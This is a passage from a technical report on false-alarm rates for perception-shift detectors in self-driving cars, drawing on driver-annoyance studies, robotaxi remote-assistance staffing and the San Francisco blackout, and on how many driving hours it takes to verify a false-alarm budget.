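Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Gating Before Commitment*, do count separate alarms on recorded drives. Their system checks whether the car's planned manoeuvre fits what nearby road users seem to intend, and blocks the manoeuvre if it doesn't. Image-processing software first turns each scene into a short text description. A small language model then reads the text and chooses one of five labels for the other road user: yield, block, merge, pass or uncertain. The score for each cycle is

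$$s_t = (1 - c_t) + d_t$$

where $c_t$ is the model's confidence in its label and $d_t$ is a number from a fixed table that says how badly the label conflicts with the geometry of the scene and the planned manoeuvre. The system smooths the score by adding 70% of the previous smoothed value to 30% of the new one. In the original version, it triggered when the result reached 0.55.

That version treated "uncertain" as half a conflict, with $d_t = 0.5$. If a car passes normally and the model outputs "uncertain" with 80% confidence, the score is $0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7$. Starting from zero, the smoothed score climbs to 0.21, 0.36, 0.46, 0.53 and 0.58, and the system triggers on the fifth cycle. As with dusk, a mild signal triggered an alarm because it persisted long enough for the smoothed score to build up.

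All nine false triggers in the first test on nuScenes arose in this way. In the revised version, "uncertain" adds no conflict and can't start an alarm by itself. Xu and Sankar also lowered the threshold to 0.35 and added hysteresis, so the alarm ends only below 0.25. They count a trigger as false if the scene contains no conflict between road users.

| Drives | Version | Triggers | Per hour | 95% interval per hour | Share of cycles under alarm |
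|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 5.86 minutes | Original | 9 | 92 | 42–175 | 5.8% |
| | Revised | 2 | 20 | 2.5–74 | 1.4% |
| comma2k19 highway, 8 minutes | Original | 203 | 1,520 | 1,320–1,750 | 45.5% |
| | Revised | 60 | 450 | 343–579 | 19.9% |

The intervals assume that triggers occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Triggers on the highway probably came in clusters, so the true uncertainty there is larger.

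The drop from nine triggers to two came from the new treatment of "uncertain", not from hysteresis. The revised version also triggered twice without hysteresis, and it spent 0.3% of cycles under alarm, compared with 1.4% with hysteresis.

Before the redesign, Xu and Sankar had set a limit of 0.5 false triggers a minute, or 30 an hour. The revised version meets this limit on nuScenes, but with only two events the true rate could easily be twice as high. The test was also favourable because it used 20 clear-weather scenes without conflicts, from the same part of nuScenes they used to set the thresholds, and they had already studied the original version's mistakes on those scenes.

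The highway result better indicates what happens on unfamiliar roads. The lane-finding software looks for a yellow centre line, which the highway recordings lack, so it fitted the lane lines in only 4.5% of frames. In 44 of the 60 triggers, the model had labelled a car ahead in dense traffic as blocking the way. Xu and Sankar count all 60 triggers as false because nothing dangerous was happening. But if an alarm is false only when perception is good enough for driving, some of them may have been justified.

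The two hourly rates aren't directly comparable, because the system ran at 2 cycles a second on nuScenes and 10 on the highway. A one-second disturbance covers two cycles on nuScenes and ten on the highway, where the smoothed score therefore has far more chances to reach the threshold. The revised version triggered 22 times as often per hour on the highway as on nuScenes, but only 4.4 times as often per cycle. Its hourly rate on nuScenes at 10 cycles a second is unknown, and multiplying the measured rate by five would only be a guess.

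Reducing false triggers also made detection somewhat worse. Xu and Sankar replayed five real crashes and road departures. In one, the original version triggered 0.1 seconds before the car began to drift, and the revised version triggered 1.1 seconds after. The earlier warning had come from the same faulty scoring of "uncertain" that caused the false triggers. Removing the confidence term $1 - c_t$ from the score would have eliminated the last two false triggers on nuScenes, but the system would then have missed two of the five failures.

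## What false-alarm rates drivers have accepted

Xu and Sankar's limit of 30 false triggers an hour is far above what ordinary drivers have accepted. In a US government study of alarm sounds, even four false alarms an hour seemed unacceptable. That study and the later field trials dealt with collision and lane warnings, which don't read a perception network's activations, but they measured how people react when a car repeatedly interrupts them for no good reason.

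### Nine weeks of false alarms

For *Inappropriate Alarm Rates and Driver Annoyance*, Lerner, Dekker and colleagues (1996) fitted alarm equipment to the private cars of 15 drivers for nine weeks. At random moments unrelated to the traffic, a speaker played a rapid beep at about 75 decibels, and the driver had to glance at a small lamp beside the windshield. If the lamp was blinking, the alarm was "real", and the driver earned $4 by pressing a button. If the lamp was off, the alarm was false and the driver didn't need to press anything.

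The false-alarm rate changed every one to three weeks. For one week, a recorded voice repeating "check light" replaced the beep. The first eight hours of driving each week always included three real alarms, so the share of alarms that were real changed with the false-alarm rate.

| Average rate of false alarms | False alarms in eight hours | Real alarms in eight hours | Share of alarms that were real |
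|---|---|---|---|
| Four an hour | 32 | 3 | 9% |
| One an hour (beep or voice) | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| One every four hours | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| One every eight hours | 1 | 3 | 75% |

Drivers rated their annoyance each day from 1 to 9, with 5 labelled "tolerable". Four beeps an hour got the highest average rating, 3.85, and annoyed drivers significantly more than any lower rate of beeps. One voice message an hour was about as annoying as four beeps. Drivers also rated how acceptable a real warning system with the same false-alarm rate would be, and only these two conditions scored below the middle of the scale.

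The averages look mild partly because a third of the drivers hardly minded any of the alarms. In the more annoying conditions, 40% to 50% of ratings were 5 or higher. Even in the least annoying conditions, about 15% of daily ratings and 25% to 30% of weekly ratings were 5 or higher.

Lerner and colleagues conclude that beeps shouldn't occur much more than once an hour, and that even this rate may be too high for many drivers. They consider the lower rates acceptable. Their participants drove about 13 hours a week, so the lowest rate still meant one or two false alarms a week.

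The study had only 15 drivers, so it gives little evidence of where below one an hour the limit lies. It also can't separate the effect of the alarm rate from the effect of the share of alarms that were real. Drivers may have disliked four an hour because of the interruptions or because nine alarms in ten were false. Lerner and colleagues expect real collision warnings to be more annoying than the study's beeps, since they can frighten people. But a real system also offers protection, which could make drivers more forgiving.

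A shift detector with the usual threshold, which flags 5% of normal frames, would raise 90 alarms an hour at 10 frames a second if flagged frames came in bursts of 20. To keep to one alarm every four hours, it could flag only 0.014% of normal frames.

### Invalid warnings in a large field trial

The University of Michigan led a much larger trial for the US Department of Transportation, described in *Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems Field Operational Test Final Program Report* (Sayer, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2011). In it, 108 drivers used Honda Accords fitted with a warning system as their own cars for 40 days, with the warnings on for the last 28. The system warned of forward collisions, drifting out of the lane, unsafe lane changes and excessive speed before curves. In a parallel trial, 18 professional drivers used trucks with the first three warnings for ten months, with the warnings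 on for the last eight.

Sayer and colleagues call a warning invalid if the system misjudged the surroundings, for example by treating a roadside sign as an obstacle. They give rates per 100 miles. The cars covered 213,309 miles in 6,164 hours, an average of 34.6 mph (56 km/h), and the trucks averaged 44 mph (71 km/h). The last column of the table uses these speeds.

| Warning | Warnings per 100 miles | Invalid warnings per 100 miles | Share invalid | Driving time per invalid warning |
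|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: forward collision | 0.40 | 0.22 | 55% | 13 hours |
| Cars: lane drift | 7.0 | 0.43 | 6% | 6.7 hours |
| Cars: lane change | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% | 145 hours |
| Cars: curve speed | 0.42 | 0.17 | 40% | 17 hours |
| **Cars: all** | 8.45 | 0.84 | 10% | 3.4 hours |
| Trucks: forward collision | 3.3 | 1.8 | 55% | 1.3 hours |
| Trucks: lane drift | 13.0 | 0.2 | 2% | 11 hours |
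| Trucks: lane change | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% | 1.4 hours |
| **Trucks: all** | 18.3 | 3.6 | 20% | 38 minutes |

Sayer and colleagues give a second figure for invalid lane-change warnings in trucks, 3.0 per 100 miles. This is hard to reconcile with a total of 2.0 such warnings, so the table uses the lower figure. *Roadmap for safety*, an article in the trade magazine FleetOwner, gives a rate of 5 per 100 miles for all invalid truck warnings, which seems to include the 3.0 figure. At that rate, a truck driver would get an invalid warning every 27 minutes.

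Car drivers rated the system well, and 72% said they would like it in their own vehicles. They got one invalid warning every 3.4 hours, close to the one every four hours that drivers found acceptable in the 1996 study. The truck drivers were more tolerant than that study would suggest. They got about 1.6 invalid warnings an hour, and some called them distracting or annoying, but 15 of the 18 still preferred a truck with the system.

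Drivers also got valid warnings that they didn't need. For example, a driver who deliberately changes lanes without signalling gets a drift warning, which is valid because the car is leaving its lane. In *Safety Impact of an Integrated Crash Warning System*, Nodine, Lam and colleagues report that cautionary drift alerts, issued when the neighbouring lane or shoulder was clear, made up about 84% of all alerts in the car trial. With the system on, drivers got an average of 8.3 alerts of all kinds per 100 miles, with individual rates from 1.7 to 28.8. At the trial's average speed, that is about three alerts an hour, with a range from 0.6 to 10.

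Car drivers got invalid drift warnings twice as often as invalid forward-collision warnings, yet they rated the drift warning more favourably, so the hourly rate of invalid warnings doesn't explain their preference. One possible reason is that only 6% of drift warnings were invalid, compared with 55% of forward-collision warnings. Another is that a drift into a clear lane only made the seat vibrate, whereas the forward-collision warning combined a sound with a short pulse of the brakes, which drivers disliked more than any other feature. Sayer and colleagues mention both explanations, but the trial can't separate them.

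Federal guidance sets a stricter limit for the most urgent warnings. *Crash Warning System Interfaces* (Campbell, Richard and colleagues, 2007) recommends that an urgent forward-collision warning cause less than one false alarm a week for objects in the car's path and one a week for objects outside it. Drivers in the car trial spent about 10 hours a week on the road, so they got an invalid forward-collision warning roughly every nine days. That rate was within the recommended limit, but drivers rated the forward-collision and curve-speed warnings lowest of the four.

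Even the recommended limit is partly a judgement call. Campbell and colleagues point out that few studies let drivers experience the full benefits of a warning system, so the research can't establish exactly how many false alarms drivers would tolerate in return. For a shift detector, one false alarm in 10 hours of driving would mean a frame false-alarm rate of about 0.006%, again assuming bursts of 20 frames.

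### Ignored warnings and muted systems

False alarms can make drivers respond more slowly to real warnings, or not at all. They can also make drivers switch the system off.

Campbell and colleagues describe a General Motors field test in which only 27% of urgent forward-collision alerts were correct. Drivers learned that most alerts didn't call for braking, and they no longer braked by reflex. This was reasonable, but it means that a driver who gets a correct alert may take time to check the road before braking. In the truck trial, some drivers who received a high share of invalid warnings said they began to ignore the system. Nearly a third of the drivers in that trial also said that invalid warnings affected their understanding of the system.

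The truck trial also provides evidence that false alarms did not make drivers much less responsive. When the gap to a vehicle ahead was closing, drivers reacted faster with the warnings on than they had before, although more than half of the forward-collision warnings were invalid. A warning system with many false alarms can therefore be better than none. The comparison doesn't show how much faster drivers would have reacted with fewer false alarms.

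Even a good shift detector raises mostly false alarms when degraded perception is rare, which could be a serious problem. If perception degrades once every 10 hours and the detector catches every case, it can raise at most one false alarm every 3.7 hours to match even the 27% share of correct alarms in the General Motors test. For half of its alarms to be correct, the limit would be one false alarm every 10 hours.

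There is less evidence on how many drivers would switch the warnings off. According to Nodine and colleagues, the trial cars had only a volume switch and a button that muted the alerts for two minutes, so the trial couldn't measure how many drivers would have turned the warnings off permanently. It is encouraging that 72% wanted the system in their own cars, but a wish stated after four weeks of warnings is weaker evidence than leaving the system on for years.

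### Can the driver see the cause?

Drivers seem to cope better with a false alarm when they can check it. The ergonomics news site Ergoweb summarises an Israeli study by Ben-Yaacov, Maltz and Shinar, which tested a device that warned drivers when they followed another car too closely. Drivers mostly slowed down when they needed to and ignored the false alerts, and they kept longer distances for at least six months afterwards. Drivers can see through the windshield whether a car is close ahead, so this kind of false alert is easy to dismiss.

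Campbell and colleagues also cite a test of lane-change warnings in which drivers didn't find 42 false alarms an hour annoying. However, these alarms were small visual signals, and most came when the driver wouldn't have noticed them or was unlikely to change lanes. The test is better evidence that people tolerate alarms they don't notice than that they tolerate alarms they understand. A shift detector could likewise show a small icon at dusk, but an icon that drivers overlook won't help when they have to act.

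Drivers may not accept a false alarm even when they can see its cause. Truck drivers repeatedly got invalid warnings for the same bridges, signs and guardrails, and Sayer and colleagues are almost certain that drivers would have rated the system higher with fewer of these warnings. They suggest that the system store the locations where drivers don't respond to warnings and suppress later ones there. This could also reduce a shift detector's false alarms at a freshly painted junction, but not those caused by a low sun, which can appear on any road.

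Drivers can also prevent some warnings once they understand them. In the car trial, the system first recorded alerts silently, at an average of 14.0 per 100 miles. After the warnings were switched on, the average fell to 8.3. The share of lane changes that drivers signalled rose from 62% to 75%, which would have avoided many drift alerts. Drivers can't prevent alerts caused by the position of the sun, except by choosing another time or route.

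Drivers will find unfamiliar input much harder to recognise as the cause of an alarm than a car ahead. Fog and darkness are obvious, but a driver who gets an alarm on a street with new lane markings or an unusual car may see nothing wrong. The cause is also hard to display. A Mahalanobis score is a single number, and although a developer can trace it to particular features, those features seldom have a meaning simple enough to show on a dashboard.

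Drivers testing a distraction warning became frustrated and annoyed by frequent alerts they often couldn't understand, according to the Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation. Some alerts came when the drivers didn't feel distracted, or while they were checking a blind spot. The test can't show whether the frequency of the alerts or the difficulty of understanding them mattered more. A shift detector with the usual threshold would have both faults, so drivers might react to it similarly.

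A visible cause could mislead the driver. A driver who sees the road well despite a low sun may decide that the alarm is false, even though the perception network has missed a pedestrian. Drivers can check a following-distance warning by looking at the car ahead, but to check a shift alarm they would need to know what the network has detected, for instance from a display that marks every road user it has found. Without such a display, they can't tell correct alarms from false ones, so a driver who ignores shift alarms will ignore correct ones too.

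### When a false alarm applies the brakes

A driver can check a false warning with a glance. If the same false alarm makes the car brake, the driver behind also has to react, and that driver never chose to have the system. We therefore can't infer an acceptable rate of false braking from the rate of false warnings that drivers tolerate.

The danger depends mainly on how much speed the car loses. Suppose the following driver starts to brake $\tau$ seconds later and then brakes in exactly the same way. If the car in front loses speed $\Delta v$, the gap between the two shrinks by

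$$\Delta g = \tau\,\Delta v$$

Campbell and colleagues cite a median reaction time of 1.15 seconds for unexpected but common events such as brake lights. They also cite a test in which 5% of distracted drivers took longer than 1.52 seconds to react to surprise braking. For two cars travelling at 100 km/h, the gap shrinks as follows:

| Speed lost by the car in front | Gap lost, median driver | Gap lost, slow driver |
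|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 3 m | 4 m |
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 21 m |
| 100 km/h (full stop) | 32 m | 42 m |

At this speed, a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of 28 metres. Brief false braking leaves plenty of room, but a false emergency stop leads to a collision unless the driver behind reacts faster than the median or brakes harder than the car in front. The average following time on freeways in the car trial was about 1.4 seconds, which gives a gap of 38 metres and still isn't enough for the slow driver. On a wet road, or with a heavy truck behind, the following vehicle may not be able to brake as hard, and the gap would shrink further.

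With the warnings on, drivers in the car trial spent 24% of the time one second or less behind the vehicle ahead. If the traffic behind a car follows equally closely, a car that makes one false emergency stop a week would do so about 12 times a year with a driver one second or less behind it. One false alarm a week is therefore far too many for an emergency stop, although federal guidance would nearly accept that rate for a warning.

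A persistent alarm is especially dangerous if the car brakes until the alarm ends. At dusk, the alarm may last for hours, so the car would stop completely. Slowing gently gives the driver behind more time to react, and is a more sensible response to a detector that can't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one.

### Takeover requests

Some cars drive themselves in limited conditions and call the driver back with a takeover request when they can't continue. If a shift detector triggers the request, a false alarm interrupts the driver much more than a beep does. Lerner and colleagues expect annoyance to depend on what the person was doing and on what the signal requires. The drivers in their study were already watching the road and only had to glance at a lamp. A driver who has been reading has to put the book away, work out what the traffic is doing and take the wheel, so drivers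 will probably accept fewer false takeover requests than false beeps.

The number of requests also depends on how soon the driver hands control back. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for the SwinB monitor, that a detector flags 5% of 20-second stretches on a clear day, 65% in rain and 98% at night. If the driver keeps control for 10 minutes after each request, an hour works out like this:

| Conditions | Takeover requests per hour | Time the car drives itself per hour |
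|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 3.7 | 23 minutes |
| Rain | 5.9 | 1 minute |
| Night | 6.0 | a few seconds |

Even on a clear day, the driver would get nearly as many requests as the drivers in the 1996 study got beeps in their most annoying week, and would still do most of the driving. A driver who waited until morning to hand back control would get only one request a night, but only because the feature would be off after dark.

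To stay within one request every four hours under the same 10-minute rule, the monitor could flag at most about 0.14% of stretches, compared with 5% on a clear day. A stricter threshold could lower the clear-day rate, but for rain and night the monitor would also have to be trained to treat those conditions as normal. This assumes that someone in the car can take over. In a driverless car, each false alarm would go to a remote operator or make the car stop by itself.

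## An alarm budget for driverless vehicles and the driving hours needed to verify it

A driverless car has nobody on board to judge an alarm, so the developer has to decide in advance what each alarm will do. It could make the car save a recording, slow down, ask a remote operator for help, or stop. A false alarm that only saves a recording does almost no harm, but one that stops the car can block an ambulance, so each action needs its own false-alarm limit.

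### Recording and slowing down

Saving a recording doesn't disturb anyone on the road, but the recordings are meant to pick out a small part of the driving for engineers to review, so the alarm rate still needs a limit. Suppose each alarm saves 20 seconds of video. A detector that flags 5% of normal frames would raise 90 alarms an hour by the earlier estimate, and the car would save half of everything it records, which is too much to serve that purpose. To save no more than 1% of the driving, the detector can raise at most 1.8 alarms an hour.

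A car that slows from 40 to 30 km/h for one minute in response to an alarm covers 500 metres and loses 15 seconds. If trips may take 1% longer, the car can lose 36 seconds an hour, which allows 2.4 such alarms an hour. A limit on the number of alarms only works if each one is short. If an alarm comes on at dusk and stays on, every trip that night takes a third longer, so a budget for alarms that slow the car should also limit the minutes under alarm.

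### How many people it takes to answer

If $V$ vehicles are driving, each raises $a$ alarms an hour and a remote operator spends $m$ minutes on each, the average number of operators busy at any moment is

$$S = \frac{V\,a\,m}{60}$$

With 3,000 vehicles, one alarm an hour and one minute per alarm, 50 people are always busy.

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), it had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time. One false alarm per vehicle per hour could occupy 50 of those agents.

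The real figure would be lower, because the cars aren't all driving at once. The fleet covers over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is about 267,000 hours of driving, or roughly 1,600 cars on the road at any moment. Answering their alarms would occupy about 27 people.

The handling time matters just as much. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo writes that an agent's answer typically reaches the car within seconds, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. At 15 seconds per alarm, seven people would be enough. But an agent would probably need longer to answer a shift alarm than a question such as whether a lane is closed, because the score doesn't show what the perception network may have missed.

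The average also understates the staff needed, because alarms don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive independently and handling times vary randomly around one minute (with an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives these waits for a workload that keeps 50 people busy:

| Operators on duty | Alarms that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | all, eventually | grows without limit |
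| 51 | 84% | 50 seconds |
| 55 | 38% | 5 seconds |
| 60 | 12% | under 1 second |

A margin of 20% is ample here, so long as the alarms really are independent.

Staffing one post around the clock would also take four people on the shift pattern used at Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Its remote staff work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four days a week, for an average of 42 hours a week. Sixty posts would take 240 people, not counting cover for breaks.

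False alarms would add to the requests that remote staff already handle. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies it asked in February 2026 refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret in its letter. The staffing numbers give only a rough upper limit. Seventy people who spend a minute on each request can answer 4,200 an hour, or about 2.6 per driving car. The actual rate could be far lower.

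Waymo's letter also says that requests per mile have fallen as the driving system improved. Motional, another of the seven, gives the example of unusual stationary obstacles, which accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If the number of other requests had stayed constant, requests about such obstacles would have fallen by about 99%, but other requests may have grown, so the true drop is unknown.

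False shift alarms won't fall in this way unless the developer refits the detector as perception improves. Fleets are also growing. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026. If the same share of the fleet is driving at any time, one false alarm an hour would keep 35 to 40 people busy instead of 27.

### When every car asks at once

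On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

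According to Waymo's later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), the power failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, answers took longer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 PM.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of that time. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of 120 seconds or more in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Together the cars drove at most 9,119 hours, so there was on average at least one such stop for every 5.7 hours of driving. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

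Nothing in the filing suggests that a shift detector triggered these requests, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo also argues that nobody can tell whether a car needed the help it got without reviewing each stop by hand. Still, the event is the best available public example of how a harmless or nearly harmless change can affect a fleet. The cars could handle most dark signals, but they sent requests at the same time because of a precaution Waymo had introduced when it had fewer cars.

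On every clear evening, a low sun also reaches every car in a city at the same time. Suppose 829 cars raise an alarm in the same minute, all 70 agents are free, and each alarm takes one minute. The last cars wait 11 minutes, and the average wait is more than five. Many alarms would then recur because the sun would still be low. The formula for $S$ does not capture this surge. If each car raised only that one alarm all day, the average workload would be less than one person.

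Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that requests also depend on each other when robotaxis block one another, as some did in pictures from the blackout. Helping them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of an outage, so the cars don't need to send a request about each dark signal. According to the filing, a sudden rise in such requests now triggers an internal alert.

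A developer could treat shift alarms similarly. When hundreds of cars raise an alarm within a few minutes, one person could answer a single question about the whole district. The software could even predict when a low sun will set off alarms. But an instruction to ignore the sun could also silence the alarm from a car whose camera the sun has blinded, so the car would need another way to detect blinding, such as comparing its cameras with its lidar.

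Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, monitors how busy its remote staff are and takes taxis out of service if necessary. Under that policy, a detector with too many false alarms limits how many taxis can run.

### Stops

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that they are generally programmed to stop and ask for help when unsure. Motional's cars typically stop, or drive very slowly, while they ask. Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars keep making their own driving decisions during a request, although those at dark traffic signals waited for an answer. If nobody answers one of Aurora's trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. So an alarm that only asks for help can still end in a stop, especially when the remote staff are overloaded.

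SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least 63 driverless cars that stopped during the blackout had to be retrieved manually. At least three of these cars got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed the fire department's response to two fires. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* adds that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

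Events other than power cuts can strand driverless cars. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of charge and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026), published later that month, covers proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

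If 1,600 cars are driving and each makes one false stop an hour, the fleet would make about as many stops every hour as Waymo's cars made in all 11 hours of the blackout, though its stops would be spread over several cities. About one in 25 of the blackout stops ended in a manual retrieval. At that rate, staff would have to fetch more than 60 cars every hour.

Suppose the company will accept one retrieval a day across the fleet because of false alarms. The fleet drives about 38,000 hours a day, so the budget is 25 false stops a day, or one for every 1,500 hours of driving. The limit of one retrieval a day is arbitrary, and the share of stops that need a retrieval would probably be lower with enough remote staff. If one stop in 100 needed a retrieval, the budget would be one false stop every 380 hours. This calculation also leaves out rear-end collisions, so emergency braking needs a much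 stricter limit than pulling over where there is room.

Too few alarms can also have serious consequences. In late 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after some had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A shift detector might usefully flag a construction zone, but that wouldn't have helped if the cars recognised the cones and barriers correctly and then planned the wrong route.

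### Fewer than one true alarm in a hundred

How many false alarms are worth accepting also depends on how often there is something to detect. Let $h$ be the number of harmful shifts per hour, $d$ the share of them that the detector catches and $f$ the number of false alarms per hour. The share of alarms that are true is then

$$\frac{h\,d}{h\,d + f}$$

Suppose harmful shifts occur on average once every 100 hours and the detector catches 90% of them. In 100 hours it then raises an average of 0.9 true alarms. If it also raises one false alarm an hour, that adds 100 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true.

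| False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|
| One an hour | 0.9% |
| One every 10 hours | 8% |
| One every 100 hours | 47% |
| One every 1,000 hours | 90% |

Improving detection hardly changes the first row. A detector that caught every harmful shift would raise the share from 0.9% to 1.0%.

A remote operator who spent one minute on each of these alarms would see one true alarm in about two hours of uninterrupted work. After a hundred false alarms, the operator could easily approve the true one out of habit. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote operator gave the car incorrect information. There is no sign that false alarms contributed, but the error shows that a developer can't assume an operator will catch every true alarm.

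The same quantities give a general rule for the budget. If a true alarm prevents harm worth $B$ on average and a false one causes harm worth $C$, the action does more good than harm as long as

$$f < h\,d\,\frac{B}{C}$$

In the example, $hd$ is 0.009 an hour. If a false stop does as much harm as a true one prevents, the budget is one false stop every 111 hours. If a true stop prevents 100 times as much harm as a false one does, the budget is nearly one an hour. If the alarm only triggers a recording, $C$ is close to zero, so the budget is large. Developers will rarely know $B$ and $C$ well, and the rule leaves out side effects such as operators who stop paying attention. But it does show that if better perception makes harmful shifts ten times rarer, the budget for false alarms shrinks to a tenth.

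Existing safety standards can accommodate an alarm budget. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no part has failed, covers cases such as braking for a harmless shadow. Developers following it define an acceptance criterion for the risk and a validation target to test against. UL 4600, an American standard for driverless products, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, both call for a structured safety argument backed by evidence. Developers could include an alarm budget in that argument, weighing the consequences of false stops against those of missed shifts.

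UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping in cars that still have a driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, usually by slowing to a stop. It waits at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless the situation is urgent. A false takeover request can therefore cause an unnecessary stop if the driver has fallen asleep.

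### How much driving proves a rate

If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate $f$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-fT}$. This falls to 5% when $fT$ is about 3. After $T$ hours without an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

$$f_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

To show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours, a developer needs 300 hours without any. If one occurs, the requirement rises to 474 hours, and if two occur, it rises to 630.

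A detector that barely meets the requirement will probably fail this test. One whose true rate is half the permitted rate has a 78% chance of raising at least one alarm in the 300 hours and so failing. One whose true rate is a tenth of the permitted rate passes about three times in four.

The rule requires very different amounts of driving for the budgets above. The per-frame rates in the table assume 10 frames a second and bursts of 20 flagged frames.

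| Action | Assumed limit | False alarms allowed per car | Harmless frames flagged | Alarm-free driving needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 20 seconds of video | 1% of driving saved | 1.8 an hour | 0.1% | 1.7 hours |
| Slow by 10 km/h for a minute | Trips 1% longer | 2.4 an hour | 0.13% | 1.3 hours |
| Ask a remote operator for a minute | 10 people busy, 1,600 cars driving | One every 2.7 hours | 0.02% | 8 hours |
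| Stop | One retrieval a day in the fleet | One every 1,500 hours | 0.00004% | 4,500 hours |

The hours in all four rows are minimums because alarms cluster, so even the first three rows may be harder to verify than they look. A drive into a low sun may produce ten false alarms and the next 50 drives none. Counting drives is safer than counting hours. If 300 alarm-free hours come from 30 ten-hour drives, then by the same rule up to 10% of such drives could still contain alarms.

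The hours needed also depend on the mix of driving conditions. Suppose the sun is low during 5% of driving. Then 300 hours of ordinary driving include only 15 hours of low sun, and even if no alarms occur in those 15 hours, the rate in low sun could be as high as one every five hours. Verifying a rate of at most one alarm per 100 hours in low sun would take 6,000 hours of ordinary driving, or 300 hours if the developer schedules the drives for early mornings and late afternoons.

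A large operator can collect the hours quickly. With 1,600 cars on the road, Waymo's fleet drives 300 hours in about 11 minutes. But those hours all come from the same time of day and, within each city, from much the same weather, so a few hundred hours spread over a year are better evidence than 10,000 hours from one afternoon.

The operator can run a new detector without letting its alarms affect the car, and have people review only the moments when it would have gone off. At one alarm per 100 hours, 300 hours of driving produce about three clips to check. Measuring how many harmful shifts the detector misses takes much longer. If harmful shifts occur once per 100 hours, the same 300 hours contain about three, and collecting even 30 would take about 3,000 hours. Reviewers would also have to find the missed shifts without the detector's help.

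### What public recordings can prove

Outside researchers depend on published recordings. The last column of the table shows the lowest false-alarm rate they could verify with each collection if a detector raised no alarms on it.

| Collection | Length with camera images | Form | Lowest rate it could prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.6 hours | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | One every 1.9 hours |
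| comma2k19 | 33 hours | One-minute segments of one highway commute | One every 11 hours |
| nuPlan | About 120 hours | Longer drives in four cities | One every 40 hours |
| BDD100K | About 1,100 hours | 100,000 clips of 40 seconds | One every 370 hours |
| NVIDIA's Physical AI driving dataset | About 1,700 hours | 20-second clips from 25 countries | One every 570 hours |

nuPlan contains about 1,200 hours of driving in all, but only about a tenth comes with the camera and lidar data that an activation-based detector needs. The rest consists of the positions and movements of road users, which are useful for testing planning software.

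BDD100K and the NVIDIA collection are long enough to verify a rate of one false alarm in 100 hours, but not one false stop in 1,500 hours. Their clips come from many separate drives, which helps when alarms cluster by drive. But the clips are short, and a detector that adds up its scores over time starts from zero in each one. The clips can't show a slow build-up that would cause an alarm after two minutes, or an alarm that stays on for an hour, and a moving baseline that averages the last five minutes can't run at all. Researchers can use the clips to estimate how often an alarm starts within the first 20 or 40 seconds, which isn't the same as the alarm rate per hour of continuous driving.

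The unfamiliar cameras are another problem, because a detector fitted to a carmaker's own camera may raise an alarm on nearly every BDD100K clip. Fitting a new detector to part of the collection avoids this but leaves fewer hours for the test. If half of BDD100K is used for fitting, the lowest rate the other half could prove is one alarm in about 180 hours, and the result would apply to the new detector, not the carmaker's.

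Oxford RobotCar, a shorter collection, may be more informative about nuisance alarms. Researchers at the University of Oxford drove the same route through the city more than 100 times between May 2014 and December 2015. They recorded about 1,000 kilometres in sunshine, rain, snow and darkness, and roadworks changed parts of the route. At an assumed 20 km/h, that is about 50 hours, enough to verify a rate of one nuisance alarm in 17 hours at best.

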